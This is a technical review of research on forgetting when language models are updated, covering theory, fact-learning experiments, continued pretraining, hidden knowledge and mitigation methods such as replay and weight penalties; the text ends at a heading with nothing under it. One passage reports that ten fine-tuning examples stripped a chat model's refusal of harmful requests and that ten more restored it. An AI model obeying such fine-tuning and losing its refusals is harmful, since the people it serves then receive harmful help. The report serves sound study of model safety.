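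The linear memory suggests a partial explanation. In that model, damage to an old answer equals the error times the overlap. KL divergence on the new task reflects how far the new answers moved, which is closer to the error, and does not directly measure the overlap. Two updates can therefore shift the new answers equally but do very different amounts of damage if one overlaps more with old knowledge.

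Researchers also disagree about whether penalising the shift prevents forgetting. In *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), a weak penalty left forgetting in an 8-billion-weight Qwen model almost unchanged, and stronger ones could reduce learning without restoring old abilities. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a penalty nearly eliminated forgetting in LoRA training of models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, though it also reduced learning. Measuring KL divergence takes little compute and a large value is a reasonable warning, but old skills still need testing when the value is small.

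### Can a learner avoid interference in principle?

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, asked what a learner would need so that it never forgets. Their learner sees tasks one at a time and may carry any extra information forward. For each task, only some settings of the weights pass a test. An optimal learner must end up with weights that pass on every task so far, whatever sequence of tasks it gets. It must therefore find a point in the intersection of all the sets of passing weights.

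A model with a single weight shows why protecting old knowledge takes memory. Suppose any value from 0 to 10 passes task 1, and training on that task sets the weight to 9. Task 2 requires a value of at most 7 or at least 10.5. A learner that stores only its current weight, and changes it as little as possible, moves to 10.5 and fails task 1. A learner that stores the whole range from 0 to 10 moves to 7 and passes both tasks.

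"Perfect memory" in the theorem means that the learner can reconstruct at least one example of every distinct kind of solution that earlier tasks have not ruled out. This does not necessarily require keeping all the old training data. The proof assumes that some sequence of tasks could narrow the possibilities down to any one kind of solution, which is plausible only if the tasks can be almost anything.

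Knoblauch and colleagues claim that continual learning is NP-hard even for linear models with a limit on the error for each example. NP-hard means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The claim looks too strong for linear models, because if the learner keeps its old examples, each one sets linear limits on the weights, and linear programming can find weights within all the limits in polynomial time. The claim is more plausible for neural networks, where the sets of weights that meet the error limits have far more complicated shapes.

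A worst-case result does not show that ordinary updates must do serious damage. Fitting a network of three neurons to a single dataset is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet developers successfully train networks with billions of weights. The theorem applies to learners that must succeed on every permitted sequence of tasks, including ones an opponent might design. A company updating a model for new tax rules faces a much narrower problem and may accept losing a few unimportant answers. Knoblauch and colleagues note that many NP-hard problems have fast approximate methods with guarantees, and that nobody had yet tried to derive one for continual learning.

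The problem is also easier when the learner can return to old data. *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) proved that a learner that sees each task once needs memory that grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If it can go through the whole series repeatedly, it needs much less memory, and the number of passes grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) argues that a learner cannot combine zero forgetting, a fixed number of weights, and updates that depend only on the previous weights and the new data. A developer who has kept old training text can drop the last condition by using that text in updates.

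Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible result for a simplified one-layer model in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*. Penalties on changing the weights only slowed training's movement towards a state that fits the new data, so they delayed forgetting but did not prevent it. Replaying old data changed that state, because the model then had to fit the old facts too. The proof relies on strong simplifications, such as reducing each fact to a subject, a relation and an object, but experiments with larger models on invented biographies gave consistent results.

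*On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, for a family of orthogonal tasks, forgetting can become vanishingly small if the network is wide enough and has enough data. The linear memory also doesn't forget under these conditions. Real updates rarely meet them, so how much a model forgets depends on how much the new material overlaps with what it has already learned and on how the developer trains it.

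## How much does a model lose when it is updated?

The measured losses range from almost everything to almost nothing. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby et al., 2026) taught a model twenty facts one after another. Under the worst training method, the model could then answer only 1% of questions about the first nineteen. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali et al., 2026) trained six models on more than a year of new web text, and their average scores on general tests barely changed. The results probably differ because the web text repeated much of what the models had already seen, while the twenty facts repeated nothing.

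### Twenty invented facts, one at a time

O'Neill and colleagues wanted facts that the model could not already know, so they had Claude Sonnet 5 invent them. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a LoRA adapter on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, and merged it into the weights before starting on the next fact. One version of the training text repeated a single sentence in two formats, while the other had 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact in a particular situation.

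They then tested each fact with five types of question, none of which had appeared in training:

| Type | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How does Zorvathine change phase? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What does Zorvathine do at temperatures under −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How could someone turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Would a Zorvathine flask stay solid with liquid nitrogen inside? | No, the cold would melt it |
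| Counterfactual | Unlike an ordinary metal, how does Zorvathine react to cooling? | It melts |

After learning one fact from a repeated sentence, models could often recite the fact without being able to use it. They scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading, which accepted replies that stated the fact but missed the point of the question, than under strict grading, which accepted only the answer the question asked for. When models learned from varied examples, the difference was only 3 to 4 points. Training on the repeated sentence for eight times as many steps did not consistently improve answers to questions that required using the fact.

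The main test came after the twentieth fact, when the researchers went back to the first nineteen. These are the strict scores, without the counterfactual questions:

| How the model learned every fact | Questions on facts 1–19 answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 27% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 31% |
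| 24 varied examples | 46% |

In the three distillation variants, the teacher was a copy of the model with the new fact in its prompt, and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities without the fact in its own prompt. The teacher either generated the answers in advance or, in the on-policy variants, supplied probabilities for answers that the student generated. Forward KL gives most weight to words that are likely under the teacher, and reverse KL to words that are likely under the student. All three variants used the varied prompts, but none did as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the model scored 2.9% after fine-tuning on the repeated statements and 36.8% after fine-tuning on the varied examples.

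These scores measure accuracy, so 46% does not mean that the model forgot the other 54%. It would have missed some questions immediately after learning each fact. Even with the fact in its prompt, the original model answered only 91% of questions correctly under lenient grading.

### Later training decides what survives

Teaching a model an important fact well may not protect that fact from later updates. O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on one fact and then on ten others, varying the training text at each stage, and repeated the test with 24 different first facts. When the ten later facts came as repeated statements, the model correctly answered 9.0% of questions about the first fact if it had learned that fact from a repeated statement, and 7.8% if it had learned it from varied examples. When the later facts came as varied examples, the scores were 47.8% and 44.2%. The later training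 text therefore made a difference of about 38 points, while the text used to teach the first fact made no clear difference. In the invented hospital example, the model could lose a dosing guideline that the vendor had taught it carefully if a later update about something else was careless.

The size of the weight changes may explain part of this. Twenty-four training steps on one sentence move the weights further than 24 steps on varied examples because they keep pushing the weights in the same direction, like the aligned errors in the linear memory. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for the size of the change, so the advantage of varied examples could come from the variety itself or from the smaller change.

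They also tried to keep the updates apart with O-LoRA, a method that adds a penalty to push each new adapter to read from directions at right angles to those that earlier adapters use. The penalty reduced the average overlap between adapters from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. Accuracy on application and composition questions was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, which is no clear gain. There was hardly any overlap to remove, since each adapter reads only 16 of this model's 2,560 directions and two adapters chosen at random would overlap by about 16/2,560, or 0.006. The result is also weak evidence about overlap between the model's internal representations of the facts, which seemed to be what mattered in the experiments on naming.

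Even the best training method damaged the model's general abilities. After the model learned just twenty facts from varied examples, its score on 100 unrelated questions about mathematics, general knowledge and formatting fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

### Six models and sixteen months of web text

Öncel and colleagues tested an update closer to how a developer would refresh a whole model. They continued pretraining six open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights each, on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value. All the text came from crawls made after the models' knowledge cutoffs, mostly between March 2024 and June 2025. They tested knowledge with Daily Oracle, the news benchmark on which Dai and colleagues found that models go stale, and split its questions into those from before and after each model's cutoff.

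Every model's average score across thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of its original. Knowledge of events after the cutoff improved in five of the six models. So did recall of events before the cutoff, although for Llama 3.1 8B that improvement rounds to zero. The recall scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts each possible answer equally, so a model that answers "yes" to everything scores badly. Part of the improvement comes from more balanced answers. On true-or-false questions about events before the cutoff, Gemma 3 1B gained 0.10 in macro-F1 but only 0.04 in accuracy.

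The thirteen-test average also masks some losses on individual tests. OLMo2 7B's average stayed at 0.73, but its score fell from 0.64 to 0.58 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and from 0.92 to 0.88 on arithmetic. Its score on a reading test rose from 0.79 to 0.84. The paper's text describes CommonsenseQA as the only test on which any model lost more than 0.02, but its full results include the 0.04 drop on arithmetic.

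Individual answers changed far more than the averages did. Each cell below gives the percentage of questions a model newly got right, then the percentage it newly got wrong. "Old" and "new" refer to events before and after the model's cutoff.

| Model | Old, true or false | New, true or false | Old, multiple choice | New, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 26.0 / 9.3 | 25.3 / 13.1 | 7.8 / 5.7 | 11.8 / 6.0 |
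| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7 / 13.1 | 20.6 / 15.6 | 2.9 / 4.0 | 6.2 / 1.5 |
| OLMo2 1B | 20.0 / 12.3 | 21.5 / 16.7 | 15.1 / 11.7 | 11.3 / 8.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 / 10.4 | 18.1 / 13.2 | 8.2 / 10.8 | 8.8 / 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 / 8.5 | 16.0 / 14.2 | 4.8 / 3.7 | 5.2 / 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 / 10.2 | 10.7 / 11.8 | 1.7 / 1.6 | 2.3 / 1.1 |

The paper is inconsistent about what these are percentages of. Its text says that the most adaptable models lost 9–16% of the old true-or-false answers "they originally had right", but its table gives percentages of all questions. Only the table's version fits the paper's definition, in which gains minus losses equal the change in accuracy. OLMo2 7B started with 62% of the old true-or-false questions right, so losing 9.3% of all questions means losing 15% of its correct answers. Gemma 3 1B and OLMo2 1B lost about 22% of theirs.

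The OLMo2 7B row also conflicts with a result elsewhere in the paper. Its gains and losses on old true-or-false questions imply that accuracy rose by 16.7 points, but the paper reports a rise from 62% to 69%, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

### The price of each new answer

Models that gained more answers also tended to lose more. Öncel and colleagues compared 191 pairs of acquisition and forgetting rates, covering different models, learning rates and other settings, and fitted a straight line:

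forgetting rate = 0.60 × acquisition rate + 0.025

If a model correctly answers 20% of questions that it got wrong before an update, it would be expected to start getting another 14.5% wrong (0.60 × 20% + 2.5%), for a net gain of 5.5 percentage points. Gains and expected losses are equal at 6.25%, so an update with a smaller gain would be expected to lower the overall score. In practice, the overall score rose in 82% of the configurations.

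The line is only a rough guide, since the correlation of 0.68 means it accounts for about 46% of the variation. For OLMo2 7B on old true-or-false questions, the formula predicts a loss of 18.1% from a gain of 26.0%, but the measured loss was 9.3%. Many of the 191 pairs also come from the same few models under slightly different settings, so they provide less evidence than 191 independent pairs would.

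Guessing complicates the picture further. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that two models that answer true-or-false questions by tossing a coin would show 25% forgetting, because half of the first model's answers would be right and the second would miss half of those. For questions with k options, they estimate the forgetting due to chance as:

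[(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1)] × (1 − accuracy after)

For OLMo2 7B on old true-or-false questions, this gives 0.38 × 0.31 = 11.8%, more than the measured 9.3%. Across all twelve results on old questions, the formula's chance rate is above the measured loss in ten and less than 2 points below it in the other two. The formula probably subtracts too much, because it assumes that a model makes a new guess after the update, whereas a slightly changed model would often repeat its old one. Even so, many of the lost answers could be changed guesses rather than lost knowledge. Changed guesses would also make gains and losses rise together, which would help produce the fitted line.

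A user who relied on one of those answers gets a wrong one either way, but the corrected figures are more useful for judging what a model still knows. Harmon and colleagues applied their correction to almost 30 combinations of model and further training, including widely used releases, and mostly found low to moderate forgetting. Forgetting was greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge, and larger models usually forgot less.

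### Why the web text did less damage

The most likely reason is that the new web text contained much of the old. Only about 30–40% of the page addresses in the crawls that Öncel and colleagues used had never appeared in an earlier crawl, though some of the other pages had changed in the meantime. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page about the French Revolution could appear in both 2022 and 2025. Training on the 2025 copy reinforces what the model learned from the earlier one, whereas the twenty invented facts were not repeated in later training.

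Öncel and colleagues go further and conclude that catastrophic forgetting results from training on entirely separate data, not from continued pretraining itself. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the revisited pages and training again. They argue that entirely new web data is impossible to assemble in practice because most developers keep their original training data secret, but removing the revisited pages would still have reduced the repetition enough to show whether it mattered.

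Several other differences probably contributed. The model had only just learned the invented facts, which contradicted ordinary knowledge, while the news events had often appeared on many pages during the original training. The tests also differed in how much guessing could help. A model that had completely forgotten an event would still get about half the true-or-false questions right by guessing, but it could hardly guess that Zorvathine melts in the cold. Finally, O'Neill and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002, compared with 0.000001 to 0.00003 for the best results in the web study, though the difference is less extreme than it looks because LoRA adapters normally need higher rates than full training.

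Fine-tuning a model on a business's own documents will usually be more like training on the invented facts than on the web crawl. For instance, the hospital vendor's 2,000 answers about one blood thinner contain nothing that would reinforce the second drug's dose.

### Learning rate and spare capacity

At a higher learning rate, a model learns more from an update but also loses more of what it could already do, and the two do not grow in constant proportion. Öncel and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B at learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0003. Its average macro-F1 on the news questions started at 0.46, peaked at 0.51 with a rate of 0.00003, and fell to 0.45 at the highest rate, where losses outweighed gains.

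On the thirteen general tests, Gemma did best at the highest learning rate, with its average rising from 0.46 to 0.52. The researchers conclude that knowledge of facts and general ability need learning rates about ten times apart. That seems too strong, because most of the rise came from a few tests on which the original model had done badly, such as a science test that went from 0.43 to 0.86. Arithmetic fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and sentence completion from 0.54 to 0.49. A developer who chose the highest rate because of the average would get a model that was worse at news and arithmetic.

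Training at a lower learning rate takes more computation. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small English models on Spanish until they reached a fixed level of skill. Lower rates caused less forgetting of English, but with diminishing returns. Once the rate was low enough, halving it again simply doubled the number of training steps.

Some models have little capacity left for anything new. According to Marek and colleagues, a language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, so a model with 6 million weights holds about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They trained one model of this size on about 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000. When training penalised changes to its earlier predictions, the first model could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. For the second, a strong penalty protected its English but stopped it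 from reaching the target in Spanish, while a weak penalty let it learn Spanish but made its English worse.

This may explain why some of the models in the web study learned so little. OLMo2 7B, originally trained on about 555 tokens per weight, gained 0.09 in macro-F1 on new events, while Llama 3.2 1B, trained on about 7,260, lost 0.01. The correlation between tokens per weight and overall gain was −0.63, but with only six models that could easily be chance, and Llama 3.1 8B did not fit the pattern. If this explanation is right, the small models that businesses use because they are cheap to run would be the hardest to update without loss, since developers often train them for a very long time.

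### Adapters, more data and later training

In the web study, training an adapter instead of all the weights made little difference to scores, provided the adapter was large enough. A LoRA adapter's rank is the number of separate directions in which it can change each weight matrix. On new events, Llama 3.2 3B's macro-F1 rose from 0.484 to 0.540 with full training, 0.525 with a rank-128 adapter and 0.534 with a rank-256 adapter. Scores on old events stayed between 0.530 and 0.537 in every case. Training the adapters took less memory than full training, but no less time.

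Adding more text did not help much either. Most of the results come from a carefully filtered set of 6 billion tokens. A broader set of 40 billion gave identical scores for two of the three models tested and a small gain for OLMo2 1B. In the two models checked during training, performance levelled off within the first third of the run, so shorter runs might work just as well.

The updated OLMo2 7B kept its five-point advantage over the version without the update after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions. Developers normally do this fine-tuning before releasing a model, and it could have undone the gain from continued pretraining. Continued pretraining had raised average accuracy on the news questions from 55% to 60%. After instruction tuning, the updated model scored 53% and the version without the update scored 48%. A further stage called direct preference optimisation, which trains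 on pairs of better and worse answers, raised the updated OLMo2 7B's score by one point but slightly reduced macro-F1 in the updated Llama 3.1 8B.

Both versions of OLMo2 7B scored 7 points lower after instruction tuning, a drop larger than the gain from the update. Some of that drop may come from the test, which required the instruction-tuned models, but not the base models, to write out their answers. Still, a developer who measures losses only around the pretraining stage could miss a larger loss later.

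The loss from one update is also weak evidence of the loss from a tenth. Öncel and colleagues divided the new text into three half-year batches and trained Llama 3.2 3B on them in order. Its macro-F1 on events before 2024 went from 0.536 to 0.552 after the first batch, 0.550 after the second and 0.535 after the third. Scores on the three new periods all ended higher than they started and close to those from a single large update. The fall from 0.552 to 0.535 is only slightly larger than the variation between repeated runs, so it may be noise. It could also be the start of a slow decline, but three rounds are too few to tell.

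### Are forgotten facts gone?

O'Neill and colleagues examined 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. To look for traces of the fact, they measured the log-probability the model still assigned to a sentence stating it. In the median case, 69% of the increase produced by the original training remained. If training had raised the log-probability of the Zorvathine sentence from −30 to −10, for example, it would now be about −16.

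Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained something from a fact the model had learned later. When asked about Zorvathine, for example, the model often replied with a more recent invented fact. The later training seems to have taught it to answer almost any question with the newest sentence, which would hide the older facts without necessarily removing them. But the evidence is indirect. Training on other short factual sentences might make any such sentence more probable, and the researchers did not show that the lost answers could be recovered.

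Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, recovered most of the answers a model seemed to have lost. They trained the model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It answered nearly all of them correctly when they did this early in the new training, and 96% when they did it at the end.

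The retraining questions did not contain the answers to the test questions, and the model could not have inferred one invented person's birthday from another's, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights. The model had lost what Zheng and colleagues call task alignment, the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular kind of question.

Safety behaviour can disappear and return in the same way. The same researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples that trained it to obey any instruction, and its score for refusing harmful requests dropped from 100% to 0%. Ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. Earlier, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) restored lost abilities by giving models the first part of the correct reasoning (*Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*).

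### How an update hides old facts

Overlap between facts can also explain this. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, note that questions about different people's hometowns resemble one another, so the keys for those facts have a part in common. Suppose every old key has an overlap of 0.2 with every new one, and the new answers all come from one group of cities. Each training step then pushes all the old answers towards that group. The model starts naming the wrong cities, but the differences between the old facts remain almost intact because the old answers move together.

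In small models trained on invented biographies, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered even though they never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. Subtracting the average shift from the models' scores for each possible answer removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

The recovery depends on normalisation, which keeps the model's internal signals at a fixed overall size. As the shared shift grows, it therefore shrinks the part of the signal that distinguishes one person from another. Learning the new facts individually requires that part, so further training reduces the shift, and the old facts become readable again.

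Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on real text. Recall of old facts again collapsed and recovered when they fine-tuned it on invented people, but never recovered when they used real products and their manufacturers. Because a product's type gives a clue to its maker, the shared shift kept helping the model with the new facts, so training did not undo it. Most business updates will probably resemble the product data, since new information about the world usually follows some pattern.

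Even then, the model still stored most of the old facts. When the researchers removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix, the model could recall most of them again. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The repair also made the model lose some of the new facts, but at equal accuracy on new facts, the repaired model recalled more old ones than the unrepaired model.

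In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) reversed about 81% of the damage from fine-tuning by doing nearly the opposite. They kept the strongest directions of the weight change and discarded the many weak ones. They mostly measured skills such as mathematics and reading rather than single facts, which might explain the difference. For now, a developer cannot assume that either repair will work for a particular update.

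Some of the loss is real. The slow decline that Palit and colleagues found remained after they removed the shared shift, because learning each new fact also disturbs individual old ones, and these disturbances accumulate. Marek and colleagues trained models that were nearly at capacity, and these could not learn Spanish without losing some English. Retraining on a few old examples can show whether a loss is real. If performance also returns on old questions that the retraining did not cover, the knowledge was still there.

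Hidden knowledge is a problem for anyone who wants to remove the old answer. Model editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT can, for example, make a model say that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found a single set of weights for each model and method that reversed many of these edits when switched off. It usually contained less than about 10% of the weights in the edited layer, and switching it off reversed 68–82% of edits that had not been used to find it. The edits had suppressed the original facts without removing them from the model.

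The same caution applies to personal data. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) warns that when a model rarely reveals private information on request, this does not show whether the information has been deleted or is still intact. A company that must erase a customer's address cannot treat the model's failure to repeat it as proof of erasure, because later fine-tuning might make the address accessible again.

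## Which ways of changing the weights lose least?

Among methods that change a model's shared weights, mixing old training data into the new has the best evidence behind it. Training a model on its own answers also limits the damage, though less reliably than the first results suggested. Penalties for changing important weights have done poorly in large tests, and methods for editing single facts still fail after tens of thousands of edits.

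### Mixing old data with new

In replay, the training program gives the model old examples alongside the new ones. It minimises a weighted average of two losses, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAMR*, write essentially as:

total loss = a × loss on the new example + (1 − a) × average loss on the old examples

A weight change that helps the new example but harms the old ones now raises the second term, so training favours changes that suit both. For example, in the linear memory with two drugs, writing the new 5 mg dose for one drug changed the other's dose from 10 mg to 9 mg. If the program then writes the 10 mg dose again, the updated drug's dose changes to 5.2 mg. A second round of both writes brings the doses to 10 mg and about 5.01 mg.

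*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) tested replay on 114 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, from May 2013 to July 2024. A model with 3 billion weights first trained on 110 billion tokens from the earliest snapshot, then on about 2.9 billion tokens for each later month. In one version, half of each month's tokens were replayed from earlier snapshots. The last update in that version therefore combined about 1.5 billion new tokens with about 13 million from each of the 113 earlier months.

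The table compares the loss of these models with that of a single model trained from scratch on all the months together. A value of 0.08 means the updated model gave the correct next token about 8% less probability on average, so lower is better.

| How the model was updated | Text from earlier months | Text from the month just learned |
|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| New text only, learning rate lowered over the years | 0.058 | −0.002 |
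| Penalty on moving important weights | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Penalty on changing the outputs | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Half old text | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half old text, learning rate lowered over the years | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Equal amounts of text from every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| New model from scratch about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Training on half old text removed about 90% of the forgetting and made the model only slightly worse on the newest month. Using equal amounts of text from every month protected performance on old text a little better, but by the end less than 1% of each update was new, so the model learned too little from it. Making the model larger helped much less than replaying old text. In shorter runs without old text, going from 1 to 3 billion weights reduced the loss on earlier months only from 0.079 to 0.072.

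Replay with a falling learning rate roughly matched the models retrained every two years and used 62% less computation. That saving depends on how often the developer needs a new model, because it is measured against the total computation for seven separate retrainings. The last retraining used 220 billion tokens, half as many as the whole series of monthly updates. A developer who wanted only a July 2024 model could have trained it from scratch with less computation.

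Replay can also worsen a model's performance on subjects that change quickly. On the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, the loss on earlier versions was −0.020 without replay, 0.020 with half old text and 0.106 with equal amounts from every month. Much of the replayed text was older than PyTorch. On the documentation of NumPy, a much older library, the loss instead fell from 0.054 to 0.029 when half the text was old. The best share of old text therefore depends on the subject, and Li and colleagues leave methods for adjusting it automatically to future work.

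### Choosing what to replay

Yang and colleagues tested replay on single facts. They used WikiBigEdit, a 2025 benchmark by Thede and colleagues that turns real changes in the public database Wikidata into questions. They taught an 8-billion-weight Qwen model 100,000 facts in order and measured the percentage of questions it answered correctly along the way.

| Training method | After 3,000 facts | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
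|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 14.7 | 13.2 | 12.0 | 12.9 |
| All weights, no replay | 60.7 | 62.3 | 52.8 | 45.8 |
| All weights, random replay | 88.0 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 89.1 |
| All weights, CAMR | 93.7 | 93.9 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| LoRA adapter, random replay | 68.7 | 64.3 | 47.7 | 41.6 |
| LoRA adapter, replay of all earlier facts | 50.9 | 87.4 | 88.9 | 92.1 |

In CAMR, Yang and colleagues' method, a small separate network selects whether to replay random old facts for each new fact, add some related ones, or skip the new fact because the model has already learned it. This was only slightly better than choosing at random. In another test with up to 16 old facts per new one, CAMR scored 98.1% and random replay 97.5%. Replaying the most similar facts scored only 88.0%, probably because it left out too many unrelated facts.

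The choice mattered more when the model learned different kinds of task. After training on financial questions, mathematics, programming and summarising in turn, the model solved 30.5% of programming problems with CAMR and 21.4% with random replay.

The LoRA results should concern businesses, which often train adapters to save money. Random replay protected the facts well when all the weights could change, but not when only an adapter could. Replaying the whole history fixed this, but it takes more compute with every update. Better settings might also help, since CAMR with an adapter still scored 82.5% after 100,000 facts.

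Developers also have to remove examples that are no longer true. If the hospital's vendor replayed last year's questions about the first blood thinner, the model would learn the old dose again. CAMR excludes old facts that conflict with a new one, but it can do this reliably only when the data show which fact replaces which.

Another decision is when to replay. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) schedules replay by how far the weights have moved instead of by the number of training steps, since the same number of steps can change a model by very different amounts. It reports less forgetting in models of 0.6 to 13 billion weights on three benchmarks.

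### When the old data are missing

A business that fine-tunes an open model usually cannot replay the original training data, because few developers publish it. Privacy rules or contracts may also require a company to delete its own old examples. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists synthetic rehearsal as one alternative, in which a model generates substitutes for the missing examples. The hospital's vendor could prompt the old checkpoint with questions about other blood thinners, have a pharmacist check the answers, and mix them into the 2,000 new examples. This protects only the subjects someone thinks to ask about.

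Replaying a small number of old examples can greatly reduce forgetting when a model learns a series of tasks. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on eight tasks, using 5,000 examples of each. Backward transfer was −13.9 points without replay and −4.3 when they added only 50 old examples to each new task. Replacing the stored answers with the model's own best answers to the same questions, generated just before each new task, improved backward transfer to −2.3, and to −0.7 with 500 examples.

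The advantage of the model's own answers needs checking, because some of the paper's numbers look wrong. When the researchers repeated the test on a second model, Qwen3-8B, one version of their method scored exactly 2.58 points higher than on the first model on each of the eight tasks, which separate measurements would almost never produce. The paper also reports that the main version beat ordinary replay by 2.9 points in average final accuracy on the first model, but the scores it lists for the individual tasks average 66.1% and 65.5%, a difference of 0.6 points.

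Chen and colleagues found that replaying the model's worst answers worked less well than replaying the stored answers. They take this as evidence that on-policy data makes replay effective, but the worst answers were on-policy too, so the result is better evidence that answer quality matters.

### Penalties on moving important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to protect old knowledge without replaying it. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

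total loss = new loss + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − old θᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and old θᵢ is its value before the update. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's answers on old data are to that weight. To estimate it, the developer computes the slope of the log-probability of each answer with respect to the weight, squares it, and averages the squares. λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. If λ is 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the penalty when its Fisher information is 100, but only 0.005 when it is 1. Training therefore mostly changes weights that have little effect on the old answers.

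Papers define λ differently. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) leaves out the division by two, so its λ of 0.5 is equivalent to a λ of 1 in the formula above.

For small changes, the penalty approximates the KL divergence between the old and new outputs on old data. But it treats each weight separately, even though the effect of changing one weight often depends on changes to others. It also relies on sensitivities measured at the old weights, which become less accurate as the weights change during training. In the small image network that Shenfeld and colleagues trained, the Fisher-weighted distance, the kind of change EWC penalises, predicted forgetting much less accurately than KL divergence did.

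In *TiC-LM*, EWC reduced forgetting about as much as a falling learning rate did, but the model learned the newest month less well. Training on a mix that was half old text was better on both measures. EWC also needs the old weights and one sensitivity value per weight in memory, which takes about 32 GB for a model with 8 billion weights at 16-bit precision.

A second penalty in *TiC-LM*, called learning without forgetting, discourages changes in the model's outputs. Its results on the web text matched those without any penalty to three decimal places, probably because it was too weak to have an effect. Li and colleagues chose their settings using only the first ten months, when the model had little to forget, so a stronger penalty might have worked better over the full decade.

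Newer methods estimate each weight's importance differently. Liu and colleagues trace how much each weight contributes to the model's chosen next word, working backwards from the output through every layer. They then make smaller updates to weights that contribute a lot to an old task. They report less forgetting than with earlier methods, but a developer still needs examples of the old tasks to calculate the contributions.

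### Restricting the direction of updates

Another family of methods lets the weights move freely, except in directions that would damage old knowledge. Gradient episodic memory, from 2017, keeps some examples of each old task and compares their gradient, h, with the gradient of the new task, g. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps the new task would hurt the old one. With a single old task, the program removes the harmful part:

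corrected gradient = g − [(g · h) / (h · h)] × h

For example, if g is (3, −1) and h is (0, 1), the dot product is −1 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). A small step using this gradient still gives most of the improvement on the new task and leaves the loss on the old examples about the same. But the program has to compute an extra gradient for every old task at every step, which would take a lot of compute for a model with a hundred previous updates.

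Other methods avoid this by working out in advance which directions the old tasks use. Adam-NSCL, for instance, allows changes only in directions that old inputs hardly use. It seems to have protected the model mainly by preventing it from learning. In Yang and colleagues' test on WikiBigEdit, it scored 18% after 100,000 facts, compared with 13% for a model with no update. After the series of four tasks, it had the best programming score, 36.1%, but scored only 7% on the financial questions, compared with 76% for CAMR.

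O-LoRA, which pushes each new adapter into directions at right angles to earlier ones, did better on that series. By the end, ordinary adapter training had lost 12.4 points on mathematics and 8.3 on the financial questions, while O-LoRA had gained 0.6 on mathematics and lost 1.1 on finance. It was much less effective for facts, falling to 48% on WikiBigEdit, and O'Neill and colleagues found no clear gain from it on invented facts. Finance and summarising probably rely on fairly different directions in the weights, so keeping them apart is easier than separating thousands of similar facts.

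### Training on the model's own answers

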